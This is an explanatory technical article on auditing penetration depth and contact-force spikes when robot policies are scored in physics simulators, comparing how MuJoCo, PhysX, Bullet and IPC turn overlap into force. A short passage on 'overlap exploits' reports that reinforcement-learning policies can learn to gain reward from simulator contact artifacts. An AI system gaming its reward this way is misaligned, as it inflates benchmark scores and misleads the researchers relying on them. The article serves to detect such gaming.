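# Auditing penetration depth and contact force spikes in robot policy evaluation

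## Overlap, contact force and what an audit is looking for

A robot policy is a program, usually a neural network, that takes in camera images and joint readings and outputs motor commands. Testing one on hardware is slow and can break things, so researchers often score policies in a physics simulator, software that computes how bodies move, touch and push on each other. Simulated bodies can overlap by a fraction of a millimetre, occasionally by centimetres, and the physics engine (the part of the simulator that does the mechanics) then applies a force to separate them. This is usually harmless, but sometimes the force throws an object out of its container, or holds it in a hand that could not hold it in reality, and the benchmark records a failure or success caused by the simulator rather than the policy. An audit of penetration depth and contact force looks for such cases by recording how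 deeply bodies overlapped and how hard they pushed on each other during each test run, then checking whether the score depends on these effects.

### Rollouts, steps and the success check

A rollout is one recorded run of the policy in the simulator, from reset to the success check or timeout. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 methods for controlling robot hands, distinguishes rollouts from references, which are poses or trajectories that researchers score before anything executes. The survey found that penetration depths, when published at all, come from references, so they describe the planned grasp rather than what happened when the policy moved the hand.

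In a typical evaluation, a random seed fixes the scene. The evaluator feeds the policy's actions to the simulator until a scripted success check passes or the action budget runs out, then moves on to the next seed. If S of N rollouts pass, the reported success rate is S/N.

The physics step is the smallest time increment that the engine simulates, and one policy action spans many of these steps. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu et al., 2026) gives physics steps of 4 ms for RoboTwin and 2 ms for LIBERO and RoboCasa, three widely used suites of simulated manipulation tasks, with tens of steps per action. *D-Grasp* (Christen, Kocabas et al., 2021), a method for training a simulated human hand to grasp objects, used a step of 2.22 ms and 13 steps per action, so the policy issued a new command about every 29 ms. A contact can begin, produce a very large force and end between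 two commands. It can also fall between two frames of a video, which at 30 frames per second are about eight 4 ms steps apart.

The success check is a short script that reads the state of the scene (is the can in the basket, is the object still in the hand?) and returns pass or fail. There is no standard for what it should contain. Of the 113 methods in Abuelsamen's survey, 98 have a stated success criterion, and no two of these criteria are the same. The checks in the manipulation suites that Zhou and colleagues discuss all read only the final state, not the physics that led to it.

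### Gap, force and impulse

During each physics step a collision-detection routine searches for pairs of bodies that touch or nearly touch. For each pair it returns one point on each surface, p₁ and p₂, and a contact normal n, a vector of length one that points from body 2 toward body 1 at right angles to the surfaces. Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, define the signed gap between the bodies as

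d = n · (p₁ − p₂).

A positive d means clear space, zero means touching, and a negative d means overlap. Penetration depth is the size of a negative gap: if d is −0.002 m, the depth is 2 mm. (The routine works on collision geometry, simplified shapes that can differ from the meshes drawn on screen. A rendered image can therefore show a clean contact where the engine has an overlap, and the reverse.)

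The contact force has two components, both in newtons. The normal force F acts along n and pushes the bodies apart. The friction force T acts along the surface and resists sliding, and Coulomb's law caps it at μF, where μ is the friction coefficient of the two materials. This cap matters for audits because it means overlap can hold objects in place as well as throw them. If overlap inflates the normal force between a finger and a mug, the friction limit rises in proportion, and a grip that would slip in reality may hold.

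Impulse is force summed over time, in newton-seconds. Over one physics step of length Δt, it equals the average force times Δt, and for a single free body it also equals mass times change in velocity. Simulators like those Beker and colleagues describe work naturally in impulses because the engine computes the velocity at the end of each step.

Suppose a 0.5 kg block rests on a table in a simulation with a 4 ms physics step. The table supports the block's weight of 4.9 N, which is an impulse of about 0.02 N·s per step. If the block starts a step 2 mm inside the table and the engine removes the whole overlap in that step, the block must move at 0.5 m/s. This takes an extra impulse of 0.25 N·s, or an average force of 62.5 N, nearly thirteen times the block's weight. If the block keeps that velocity after the step, it hops about 13 mm into the air. With a 2 ms step, removing the same overlap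 takes a velocity of 1 m/s and an average force of 250 N. Because halving the step quadruples the force, the size of a force spike is hard to interpret without the step length.

### The ideal contact rule

Real bodies do not overlap like this. Their surfaces deform slightly, and the force between them comes from repulsion between atoms at very short range. Nobody can simulate that at the scale of a robot, so contact models settle for reproducing what contacts do, which according to Beker and colleagues is to prevent surfaces from passing through each other and to dissipate energy when they slide. For rigid bodies, the ideal rule in the normal direction fits on one line:

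d ≥ 0, F ≥ 0, d × F = 0.

The surfaces do not overlap, contact pushes and never pulls, and because the product of gap and force must be zero, there is force only where the gap is zero. Together with Coulomb's law of friction, these are called the Signorini–Coulomb conditions. In a simulator that advances in steps, the gap rule applies to the end of each step. If v is the normal velocity after the step, F may be positive only when d + vΔt = 0, meaning the surfaces are exactly touching when the step ends.

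Engines meet this rule only approximately, partly by design. Under the strict rule, once d is negative, the whole overlap must disappear within one step, as with the hopping block. Beker and colleagues warn that this can cause large corrective velocities and jitter, so many engines spread the correction over several steps and tolerate some overlap meanwhile. Limited computing time adds further error. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *IndustReal*, a system for training robots on assembly tasks in simulation, call spurious interpenetration "unavoidable" in simulators that handle many contacts, especially at real-time speed. Some overlap in a rollout is therefore expected, and an audit needs to establish how much there is and what it does.

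### Noise, artifacts and exploits

Solver noise means the small overlaps and force fluctuations that approximate contact solving produces in any rollout. The block on the table might rest a tenth of a millimetre too low while its contact force fluctuates around 4.9 N. For the task's purposes, a real block would sit in the same place.

A contact artifact is motion or holding force that the engine's contact handling produces and real bodies would not show. It can help or hurt the policy, and it can occur even when the policy does nothing unusual. Zhou and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for motion that starts at a contact and that neither the robot's own contact nor gravity explains. Their definition suits a detector of thrown objects, but it excludes false holding, which they treat as a separate simulation error (they found objects stuck to a fully open gripper). The wider definition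 is better for an audit because false holding is the artifact most likely to make a policy look better than it is.

An overlap exploit is policy behaviour that gains reward or success from a contact artifact and would lose it without the artifact. It doesn't require intent, because reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and reward, strengthens any behaviour that earns reward in the simulator, including behaviour that depends on the simulator's contact artifacts.

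Exploits of this kind are older than today's robot policies. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who evolve virtual creatures. Some of the creatures shrank to a few cells, which caused the simulator to take large time steps. A corrective force then gave them "free" energy, and they vibrated and drifted swiftly across the ground. Tang and colleagues raise the same worry about assembly, where an agent can exploit inaccurate collision dynamics for reward and learn behavior that is unlikely to work on a real robot.

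According to *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a paper on force-based grasping, policies frequently learn to exploit physics that holds only in the simulator. Its typical example is unrealistic friction, so not all of these exploits involve overlap. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) reports that when several assembly policies were moved to hardware, those that grasp cleanly and insert directly transferred better than those that exploit the simulator's contact dynamics. Training does little to discourage such behaviour in at least one well-studied area, turning an object within a robot hand. Abuelsamen reviewed 21 methods for this task and found none that penalises interpenetration in the policy's reward.

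### Why the success rate cannot separate them

A pass or fail result does not distinguish between noise, artifacts and exploits. In one RoboTwin episode recorded by Zhou and colleagues, the policy LingBot-VA places a can inside a basket and lets go. Within a single physics step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although the robot isn't touching it, and it flies out. The benchmark counts this as a failure. RoboTwin's own scripted demonstrations, which use exact object positions, fail in the same way, so the failure is hard to attribute to poor control. Zhou and colleagues built SimuGuard, an auditing plugin presented in October 2026, to trace such events. It records every physics step of an existing benchmark, flags motion that neither the robot nor gravity explains, and replays episodes exactly or with one engine setting changed.

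The error can also favour the policy. Christen and colleagues compared their learned grasps with a baseline that holds the hand in a fixed pose around the object. Where the hand overlapped the object deeply, the object could become "entangled within the hand mesh" and could not fall. A grasp counted as successful if the object did not fall for five seconds. On one bowl the baseline scored 100%, against 50% for the learned policy, whose hand overlapped the bowl far less. Nobody trained the baseline to do this, so the result is an artifact rather than an exploit, but a policy trained on that success measure alone would be rewarded for the same kind of overlap.

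A partial remedy is to count only successes in which the overlap stayed shallow. Tang and colleagues did this for a peg insertion task. They sampled 1,000 points on and inside the peg, took the deepest overlap in each episode, and recomputed the success rate under depth limits from 0.5 to 2 mm and with no limit. Their best training method discarded episodes with more than 1 mm of overlap and discounted the others by depth. The resulting policy succeeded in 84.9 to 87.6% of episodes, whichever limit applied, which is good evidence that its score did not depend on deep overlap. As a general audit, however, a depth limit is crude. It would exclude the thrown can without establishing that the placement was good, and it would also exclude episodes in which a brief deep overlap had no consequences.

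### The audit's three questions

*Is the contact physically possible?* The auditor compares the simulated contact with what the real objects could do. A millimetre of overlap is plausible between a fingertip and a foam brick, which may well compress that much, but impossible between a steel peg and a steel wall. Force can be checked the same way. A contact force of several hundred newtons would break a real thin plastic cup, even if the success check passes.

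Whether a penetration depth is abnormal depends on the simulator. A depth that would be impossible between real steel parts may be routine for a given engine, step length and contact setting, in which case it appears in both good and bad rollouts. The right comparison is therefore with healthy rollouts in the same set-up. An abnormal value can still be physically realistic. A robot arm that slams into a table produces a force spike far outside the usual range, and a real arm would too, so that spike is a finding about the policy.

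*Did the outcome depend on the artifact?* Even a large artifact may not affect the outcome. In LIBERO, Zhou and colleagues found that 650 of the 2,000 stored starting states place objects inside the floor or the table, up to 37.7 mm deep, and that the physics engine pushes them out at up to 1.83 m/s. The objects come to rest before the policy acts. The policy under test succeeded in 96.2% of the episodes that began this way and in 94.8% of the others. To determine whether the artifact changed the outcome of a single episode, an auditor has to rerun that episode with the artifact removed and everything else held fixed.

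An exploit requires more than a yes to this last question, because an artifact can also help a policy succeed by accident. For example, some of the cans that the engine threw out of RoboTwin's basket landed back in it, and the benchmark counted those episodes as successes. A policy would be exploiting the artifact if it repeatedly pressed objects into overlap across rollouts and stopped succeeding once the overlap no longer produced a force.

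## How physics engines turn overlap into force

If RoboTwin's can starts 20 mm inside the floor of its basket, the PhysX engine throws it out at 4.2 m/s under the benchmark's settings, while the MuJoCo engine pushes it out at about 1 m/s. The geometry is the same, but the engines differ in their contact models (the formulas that convert gap and velocity into force) and in a few settings that benchmark builders choose or leave at their defaults.

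### One physics step

A simulation step begins with collision detection. Beker and colleagues describe two standard algorithms for convex shapes (those without dents or holes). Gilbert–Johnson–Keerthi finds the distance between separated shapes, and the Expanding Polytope Algorithm estimates the penetration depth and contact normal of overlapping ones. Engines usually represent objects with cavities as collections of convex pieces. RoboTwin's basket has 54 pieces and the can has 22, so one placement can produce many contacts at once.

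The engine then assembles constraints: for every contact, a target for the relative motion along the normal, and a rule for how strictly to enforce it. Next, the solver looks for forces that meet all the targets together. For a single contact, the force F changes the normal velocity according to

v⁺ = v_free + G F Δt,

where v_free is the velocity the contact would have at the end of the step without any contact force, v⁺ is the velocity with it, and G is the inverse of the mass that the force has to move. (For a free body pushed through its centre against a fixed one, G = 1/m.) Finally, the engine integrates, which means that it adds v⁺Δt to the positions.

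Abuelsamen identifies three points in this sequence where overlap enters, one of which is integration. Many engines constrain velocities rather than the resulting positions, so any approach speed left after the solve becomes overlap of about that speed times Δt. A fingertip still closing at 0.5 m/s moves 2 mm in a 4 ms step, so if it started 1 mm from the object, it ends 1 mm inside. Engines that require the gap to be non-negative at the end of the step avoid this. Abuelsamen gives the example of Dojo, a research simulator that kept a robot's feet above the floor at every step length its developers tested.

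Constraint assembly is another source, because many engines deliberately make contacts compliant, so that they yield under load. The resting overlap is then the load multiplied by the compliance. The last source is an unfinished solve. Most solvers refine the forces in repeated passes and stop after a fixed number, which leaves an error that is larger when contacts are redundant or a heavy body presses on a light one. A robot hand around a small object has both problems, and the redundant contacts can also produce spurious internal forces. Abuelsamen found no paper that measured which of the three sources dominates in a grasp.

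### Springs and dampers

The simplest compliant model treats a contact as a spring that resists overlap. Write δ for the penetration depth, so that δ = −d when the gap d is negative, and δ̇ for the rate at which the depth grows. Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, give the version that the simulator Drake used in their tests:

F = k δ (1 + b δ̇),

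with F set to zero when the bodies are apart or when the bracket turns negative. The stiffness k is in newtons per metre. The dissipation b makes the force larger while the bodies approach and smaller while they separate, so the contact absorbs energy.

Acosta and colleagues fitted k and b to 550 recorded tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table and got k = 10,800 N/m and b = 0.4 s/m. With these values, a contact 2 mm deep produces 21.6 N when the bodies are at rest, 25.9 N when they close at 0.5 m/s, and 17.3 N when they separate at the same speed. Given k and b, an auditor can recompute the force from only the depth and its rate of change.

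At rest, the depth equals load divided by stiffness. If one contact point carried the whole weight of the 0.37 kg cube, the cube would sink 0.34 mm. The fit for Bullet, another engine in the comparison, gave a stiffness of only 1,800 N/m, at which the cube would sink 2 mm. Yet the two simulators reproduced the real tosses about equally well, with average position errors of 13.5% and 14.9% of the cube's width and the same average rotation error of 16.5 degrees. Acosta and colleagues warn that stiffness may not mean the same thing in different engines, so the sixfold ratio is only indicative, but a simulator can still match how an object moves without getting its overlap right.

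Stiffer springs reduce the overlap but require shorter time steps. With a simple integrator and no damping, a spring is stable only if the time step Δt stays below 2√(m/k). For a 10 g object and the cube's fitted stiffness, that limit is 1.9 ms, less than half of RoboTwin's step. Drake avoids this limit by solving implicitly for forces that are consistent with the motion they cause, while other engines change the contact law.

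### MuJoCo: choosing the resting depth

MuJoCo, which runs LIBERO and RoboCasa, starts from the acceleration that a contact should have and works back to the force. For an overlapping contact with separating velocity v, MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of the engine's documentation, defines a reference acceleration

a_ref = k δ − b v,

which is a spring and damper again, but per unit of mass. MuJoCo then blends this with a_free, the acceleration that the contact would have without contact force:

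a = w a_ref + (1 − w) a_free.

The weight w, which the documentation calls the impedance, lies between 0 and 1. The contact is almost rigid when w is near 1 and exerts almost no force when w is near 0. For a single free body the resulting force is F = m w (a_ref − a_free), so the force scales with the body's mass. The blend is exact only for an isolated contact and is an approximation when several contacts interact.

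Users set k, b and w through two attributes. The first, solref, holds a time constant T and a damping ratio ζ, by default 0.02 s and 1. The second, solimp, describes how w varies with depth. By default it rises from 0.9 at first touch to 0.95 at 1 mm and stays there. According to MuJoCo's *Modeling*, the chapter on building models, the engine converts these into

b = 2 / (w_max T) and k = w / (w_max² T² ζ²),

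where w_max is the upper value of w, 0.95 by default.

The resting depth follows in two lines. For an object at rest under gravity, a and v are zero and a_free is −g, so the blend becomes

0 = w k δ − (1 − w) g.

If w is constant, k equals 1/(w T² ζ²), and solving for the depth gives

δ = g (1 − w) T² ζ².

An object's resting depth does not depend on its mass. A heavier object needs a larger contact force to support it, and MuJoCo scales the force by the same factor. With the default solref, the depth is 0.2 mm at w = 0.95 and 0.4 mm at w = 0.9. Doubling the time constant quadruples the depth. An object resting on several contact points sits shallower because each point carries only part of the weight.

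In the formula, depth is independent of mass only when the load is proportional to mass, as gravity is, although the documentation states this independence for any constant external load. An extra force P pressing on the object changes g in the formula to g + P/m. Under a 5 N push, with w = 0.95, a 1 kg object rests 0.3 mm deep and a 100 g object rests 1.2 mm deep. Grasping is closer to the 100 g case, because fingers often press on a small object with many times its weight. No paper in Abuelsamen's survey reported the depth at a fingertip under a grasp load.

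A user can't make MuJoCo's contacts arbitrarily stiff. The documentation requires the time constant T to be at least two physics steps, because shorter values can make the simulation unstable. MuJoCo enforces this minimum unless the user disables the check. With a 4 ms step, the shortest permitted time constant is 8 ms. Zhou and colleagues disabled the check and tried 4 ms and 1 ms, and their scene diverged at both values.

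MuJoCo can also produce force without overlap. Each shape has a margin, a layer around its surface, and contact forces begin when the distance between two shapes falls below the sum of their margins. Separately, Abuelsamen notes that MuJoCo's friction approximation lets a sliding contact carry force across a small gap. A contact force recorded at zero depth is therefore not necessarily an error.

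Several newer engines have adopted the same parameters. Genesis follows the solref and solimp convention and scales contact stiffness so that light and heavy bodies respond alike (*Rigid constraint model*). Newton converts a contact's stiffness and damping into solref, and uses MuJoCo's defaults if either value is zero or negative (*MuJoCo Integration*).

### PhysX: removing the overlap within the step

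PhysX, NVIDIA's engine, runs RoboTwin, RoboDojo and RoboLab. It treats contact as a hard constraint on velocity. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, derive such a constraint from the ideal rule that the gap at the end of the step, d + v⁺Δt, must not be negative:

v⁺ ≥ −d/Δt.

While the bodies are apart, this lets them approach just fast enough to touch at the end of the step. PhysX generates contacts before surfaces meet so the solver can slow a fast finger before it enters an object. Every shape has a contact offset, and the engine creates a contact once two shapes are closer than the sum of their offsets. SAPIEN, the simulator that connects RoboTwin to PhysX, sets this offset to 10 mm per shape.

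Once the bodies overlap, d is −δ and the same inequality demands separation:

v⁺ ≥ δ/Δt.

An overlap of 21.5 mm removed in one 4 ms step requires 0.0215/0.004 = 5.4 m/s. If the object keeps that speed, it can rise almost 1.5 m. For RoboTwin's 10 g can, the impulse is 0.054 N·s and the average force over the step is 13 N, more than a hundred times the can's weight. The depth of 21.5 mm is the median that Zhou and colleagues recorded at the start of 99 ejections in the can task, where the can's velocity changed by 4.36 m/s. (The overlap in those episodes was a false contact from collision detection, but the solver responded to the reported depth as if it were real.)

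NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* has an entry on this titled "Overlapping objects explode". It attributes the large velocities to trying to resolve penetration in a single step, and adds that drastically shortening the step in a running simulation can have the same effect. δ/Δt predicts this, as it does for the hopping block.

The guide's main remedy is the depenetration limit, v_max. With it, the required separation speed becomes

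the smaller of δ/Δt and v_max.

At a limit of 1 m/s, the 21.5 mm overlap takes about 22 ms to clear, or five to six steps. At 0.1 m/s it takes 215 ms. If something keeps pressing the objects together, they may never separate. The Unity game engine's manual page for the same limit, *Physics.defaultMaxDepenetrationVelocity*, warns that very large values can cause instability and overly small ones can make depenetration fail.

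PhysX also has separate iteration counts for position and velocity. *Physx rigid body dynamics resting contact*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, names PhysX's two solvers, projected Gauss–Seidel and temporal Gauss–Seidel, both of which repeatedly correct each contact in turn. Position iterations address the overlap. Velocity iterations follow and, according to NVIDIA's guide, reduce the energy that depenetration added. The guide suggests temporarily raising the number of velocity iterations as a second remedy for exploding objects. NVIDIA's *Advanced Collision Detection* describes a function that limits the impulse at each contact, so a force record that never exceeds some round number may reflect such a cap.

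### Bullet and ODE: removing a fraction per step

Bullet and the older Open Dynamics Engine (ODE) use a compromise between slow springs and one-step removal. Le Lidec and colleagues describe it as a Baumgarte correction, an extra separation velocity proportional to the depth and to 1/Δt. The constant of proportionality is the error-reduction parameter, or ERP, which is the fraction of the overlap that the engine tries to remove in one step:

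v⁺ ≥ ERP × δ/Δt.

An ERP of 1 reproduces the hard rule above. With an ERP of 0.2, a common default, and a 4 ms step, a 20 mm overlap requires an exit speed of 1 m/s rather than 5 m/s. The contact can only push, so a free object keeps roughly that speed instead of slowing down as the overlap shrinks. The formula still divides by Δt, so halving the step doubles the exit speed unless the user also lowers the ERP.

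In Bullet, the correction also compensates for unfinished solves. Acosta and colleagues point out that Bullet's solver may stop after a fixed number of iterations, before it converges, and the engine then relies on the Baumgarte term to enforce the contact. They contrast this with Drake, which makes the solver converge at every step.

### Methods that prevent overlap

Incremental Potential Contact (IPC), a method from computer graphics, prevents bodies from overlapping at all. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Midas*, built a robot simulator on it. Midas treats each step as a minimisation problem. Among the energies that it minimises is a barrier that depends on the distance d between surfaces. Apart from a stiffness factor, the original IPC barrier is

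B(d) = −(d − d̂)² ln(d/d̂) for 0 < d < d̂,

and zero beyond d̂, a small clamping distance that the user chooses. As d approaches zero the barrier grows without bound, and its slope supplies the contact force. Before accepting any movement towards the minimum, the solver also checks the whole path for collisions and shortens the movement if necessary. The bodies therefore cannot pass through each other even when the solver stops early.

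The guarantee holds only if the simulation starts without intersections. LIBERO's stored states with objects inside the floor or table would be invalid until someone repaired them. The benefit is clear with tight assemblies and thin objects. Chen and colleagues had a simulated gripper pick up a cup with walls about 2 mm thick. In Bullet, one jaw went through the wall, and the cup stayed stuck to the gripper after it opened. In Midas, the gripper held and moved the cup without intersection, even at ten times the force.

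They also trained a peg-insertion policy in each simulator, with 5 mm of clearance around the peg. In 200 tests of each policy, every successful insertion in Midas ended within the clearance. In Bullet, 95% of the final positions were outside the clearance, so the peg overlapped the wall while the task counted as complete.

Contact forces can be unrealistic even when objects never overlap. IPC applies them across a small positive gap whose size depends on d̂, and they could still reach ten times the grip force, which might crack a real cup. An audit of penetration depth will always pass in such a simulator, so the audit has to check contact force instead.

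Zhou and colleagues compared Rigid IPC, a version of the method for rigid bodies, with MuJoCo and PhysX on 13 difficult contact scenes that contain no robot. Rigid IPC kept every pair of bodies more than 0.09 mm apart, and neither it nor MuJoCo produced abnormal speeds. PhysX failed on one scene, in which a heavy cube lands on a light one. The overlap reached 32 mm and the light cube left at 63 m/s, whereas no body in the scene exceeded about 3 m/s in Rigid IPC. Removing 32 mm of overlap in a single 2 ms PhysX step would require only 16 m/s, so the δ/Δt rule gives the scale of an ejection speed but not an upper bound.

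### One can, one basket, 300 poses

To compare PhysX and MuJoCo, Zhou and colleagues placed RoboTwin's 10 g can in its 0.5 kg basket on a table, without a robot. They chose 300 positions and orientations of the can close to one from a recorded ejection, and 288 of these began with at least 5 mm of overlap. Both engines used the same collision pieces, masses and 4 ms time step. Each run started with the can at rest and lasted half a second. A can counted as thrown if it reached at least 1 m/s and travelled at least 4 cm. The removal time is the initial overlap divided by the exit speed.

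| Engine and setting | Thrown | Exit speed | Distance | Removal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s | 155 cm | 2.6 ms |
| PhysX, can of 100 g instead of 10 g | 90% | 6.86 m/s | 73 cm | 3.3 ms |
| PhysX, 32 position and 8 velocity iterations instead of 10 and 1 | 90% | 16.78 m/s | 200 cm | 1.4 ms |
| PhysX, depenetration limit 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s | 10 cm | 16.5 ms |
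| PhysX, depenetration limit 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 3.7 cm | 169 ms |
| MuJoCo, default time constant of 20 ms | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 2.8 cm | 38.6 ms |
| MuJoCo, time constant of 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 m/s | 3.8 cm | 10.6 ms |

Making the can ten times heavier hardly changed how often PhysX threw it, because the required speed, δ/Δt, does not depend on mass. The solver applies whatever impulse is needed to reach that speed, so a heavier can gets a larger push. The exit speed fell by about a fifth, probably because the heavier can also pushes the free-standing basket backwards, so the basket's movement accounts for more of the separation.

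More iterations don't help for a different reason. They bring the solver closer to its target, which is to remove the whole overlap immediately. In this test the exit speed nearly doubled. This may be because temporal Gauss–Seidel, as Abuelsamen describes it, divides the step into substeps as it iterates, so more iterations leave less time for each correction. The test does not isolate the cause. It also does not refute NVIDIA's advice about velocity iterations, since Zhou and colleagues raised the position and velocity iterations together. In a separate run that began 20 mm deep, however, raising the position iterations to 32 increased the exit speed from 4.2 to 11.9 m/s.

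The depenetration limit works because it directly lowers the target speed. With the limit at 1 m/s, PhysX still threw the can in 65% of poses, which is less surprising given that the threshold for "thrown" is also 1 m/s, but the median distance fell from 155 to 10 cm. With the limit at 0.1 m/s, PhysX threw no cans, but the time to remove the overlap rose to 169 ms, more than forty physics steps.

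Exit speed depended on depth in a way that the δ/Δt rule does not predict. With RoboTwin's settings, the median exit speed was 0.13 m/s for overlaps below 10 mm and 9.4 m/s for deeper ones. When Zhou and colleagues pushed the can straight down into the basket floor, it left at no more than 0.04 m/s from depths up to 10 mm, although removing a 10 mm overlap in one step takes 2.5 m/s. The engine can evidently clear a shallow overlap without the object keeping the speed used to separate it. The velocity iterations may be responsible, since they are meant to remove that energy. In an audit, a moderate overlap in PhysX may therefore have no visible effect, while one twice as deep ends the episode.

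MuJoCo's lower figures come mostly from its time constant, T. For one ideal contact with a damping ratio of 1, its equations give a time of about 2.7 T to remove the overlap, or 54 ms at the default T. The measured time was 38.6 ms. Making the contact stiffer by reducing T to 8 ms, the shortest value MuJoCo allows at this step length, raised the share of objects thrown from 5% to 42%.

The same holds for Bullet, which Zhou and colleagues tested only on the straight push into the floor. From 20 mm, the can left at 1.02 m/s with Bullet's default settings, almost the same as MuJoCo's 1.05 m/s. With the ERP raised to 0.8, it left at 10.22 m/s, faster than it did in PhysX from the same position. Bullet adds a 1 mm margin to each shape, so its overlaps were 2 mm deeper. The ERP formula predicts about 4.4 m/s with an ERP of 0.8, so it too underestimates the ejection speed when an object touches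 many collision pieces at once.

### Depth and force are partly settings

Penetration depth and contact force therefore depend on the simulator's configuration as well as the policy's behaviour. Halving MuJoCo's time constant reduces the resting depth to a quarter, and lowering PhysX's depenetration limit replaces a short force spike with a longer overlap, even if the policy does nothing differently. Step length also affects both quantities and can determine whether a grasp holds. Abuelsamen recounts an experiment by Erez and colleagues, MuJoCo's developers, in which a simulated hand gripped a capsule in four engines. The longest step at which the capsule stayed in the hand differed between engines by a factor of 500.

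Published depths are therefore hard to compare. Abuelsamen lists figures from several engine papers. One is a calculated bound for a point mass at rest, another comes from dropping a humanoid robot, and a third comes from dropping small simple shapes, so their differences are weak evidence of how the engines differ. The papers also often omit necessary settings, and none of the engine papers in Abuelsamen's survey gives a default physics step.

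Even the simulator's name may not identify the contact model. Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's robot-learning framework, normally runs on PhysX but can now also use a version of MuJoCo's solver through Newton. An evaluation that reports only "Isaac Lab" therefore doesn't show whether its contacts follow PhysX's one-step removal or MuJoCo's soft constraint. At the settings in the basket test, PhysX threw the can in 91% of poses and MuJoCo in 5%.

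## Recording contacts and measuring penetration depth

Penetration depth and contact force both depend on the simulator's configuration, so a useful record includes the engine settings and the state of every body and contact at every physics step.

### What to record

| Record | When | Why the audit needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Pose of every body, velocity of its centre of mass | Every step | To recompute depth later, with any geometry |
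| Actuation: joint targets, motor forces, other applied forces | Every step | To separate the robot's pushes from the engine's |
| Contact pairs, down to the collision pieces | Every step | To locate the overlap |
| Depth, normal and impulse of each contact | Every step | To see what the solver responded to |
| Step length, iterations, contact offsets or margins, stiffness, depenetration limit, engine version | Once, and at any change | To interpret depth and force |
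| Seed and starting pose of every body | Once | To rebuild the scene |

SimuGuard, from Zhou and colleagues, stores most of this. Before each step, it saves drive targets and joint forces in PhysX, or control inputs and applied forces in MuJoCo. After the step, it saves the pose and velocity of every body. It also saves the contacts with their impulse and depth, merged into one entry per pair of bodies.

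The starting poses are on the list because a seed does not always fix the scene. In the version of LIBERO that Zhou and colleagues audited, fixtures are placed with a random generator that the seed doesn't control. Benchmark code can also change the state between steps, as when the code for a RoboCasa fixture sets the angle of its door. An exact replay needs those changes as well as the motor commands.

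Contacts and poses also need to come from the same point in the simulation step. The simulator detects collisions at the start of each step, so the depth it reports corresponds to the poses at that point, but a recorder that runs after the step saves the poses at the end. When a finger is closing fast, pairing a contact with the wrong poses can shift the depth by 2 mm.

### Why the log has to cover every physics step

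A log that keeps only the state at each policy action in LIBERO has a 1 in 25 chance of catching a contact that lasts one simulation step. The chance is about 1 in 8 for a 30-frame-per-second camera in RoboTwin.

The data left in such a log can be misleading. RoboTwin's can left the basket at 22 m/s, or 73 cm per camera frame. One frame would show the can resting in the basket and the next in mid-air, with no overlap in either. An auditor might well conclude that the gripper had flung it.

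If storage is tight, the recorder can keep only the deepest overlap and the total impulse since the last saved frame. This preserves the size of an event but loses the order of events within the interval, so the auditor can't tell whether the overlap came before or after the object sped up. That order is the main evidence for what caused the motion.

### Recording without changing the run

A recorder could alter the simulation it observes, for instance by triggering an extra calculation that changes the solver's starting guess. Zhou and colleagues attached their recorder by wrapping the engine's step function, and left the evaluator, benchmark and policy code unmodified. When they compared runs with the recorder on and off, the trajectories of all 59 tracked bodies in RoboTwin and all 26 in RoboDojo were identical. Both benchmarks run on PhysX. Zhou and colleagues list no equivalent comparison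 for MuJoCo, so anyone who attaches a recorder to a MuJoCo benchmark should repeat the check.

The time the monitor adds varies by engine. In SAPIEN it adds 7.5 to 11.6 ms per physics step, so a simulated second takes about two to three seconds longer to compute. In MuJoCo it adds 2.8 ms per step on LIBERO, which lengthens the evaluation by 23%. In Isaac Sim it adds 6.9 to 18.4 ms, but this is only 3 to 7% of the episode's running time.

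The 96 failed RoboTwin episodes that Zhou and colleagues replayed average about 25,000 steps each, and recording one at SAPIEN's rates adds three to five minutes. Storage is a smaller problem. SimuGuard writes 85 to 105 bytes per step in SAPIEN and 659 in LIBERO, or two to three megabytes per episode in both. A simpler recorder will need more, since one body's pose and velocity alone take 13 numbers, or 52 bytes in single precision.

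The delay doesn't affect the physics as long as the simulator waits for the recorder before taking the next step. It could matter if the policy runs on a real-time clock, because the slower simulation would change how many steps pass between commands.

### Reading depth from the engine's contact report

The easiest way to measure penetration is to read the depth the engine has already computed for each contact, though that value isn't always easy to find. Abuelsamen notes that the contact sensor in Isaac Lab returns force, duration and an average contact point but no depth. For RoboDojo, which uses Isaac Lab, SimuGuard instead reads the depth from the contact report of the underlying PhysX engine.

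A contact report also contains pairs that are not touching. PhysX lists the contacts that it creates in advance, up to 20 mm apart in RoboTwin, with a positive separation. If s is the reported separation, the depth is

δ = max(0, −s).

A script that takes the absolute value of the signed distance s would turn a 15 mm gap into a 15 mm overlap, and one that counts every entry in the contact report would overstate how often the bodies touch. Collision margins such as Bullet's also shift the measured distance.

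A negative separation can also be wrong, as in the false contacts behind RoboTwin's can ejections. Zhou and colleagues traced the error to the Gilbert–Johnson–Keerthi routine, which builds and refines a small triangle as it searches for the closest points of two shapes. PhysX 5.3.1 discards a triangle with corners a, b and c as too thin to use when

|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³,

with lengths in metres. The left side is four times the square of the triangle's area, so the test rejects small triangles as well as thin ones. A right triangle with two 18 mm sides gives 1.05 × 10⁻⁷, just under the limit of 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. Pieces of a thin basket wall are often that small. When the routine rejects a good triangle, it stops early with the wrong closest points. The engine then picks the wrong face of one piece and reports a depth equal to the gap plus the thickness of that piece. When the can left at 22 m/s, PhysX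 had reported a 27.5 mm overlap between two pieces that were 21 mm apart.

The recorded poses alone can expose such an error, because overlap cannot grow by more than the surfaces move toward each other. In these events, the can moved less than 1 mm during a step in which PhysX reported a new overlap of about 20 mm. Zhou and colleagues also calculated the true distances for a bowl-stacking task. Of 21 contacts that PhysX reported as deeper than 5 mm at the start of an ejection, 16 were between pieces that did not intersect. Four were real overlaps of 12 to 18 mm, and one remained unexplained.

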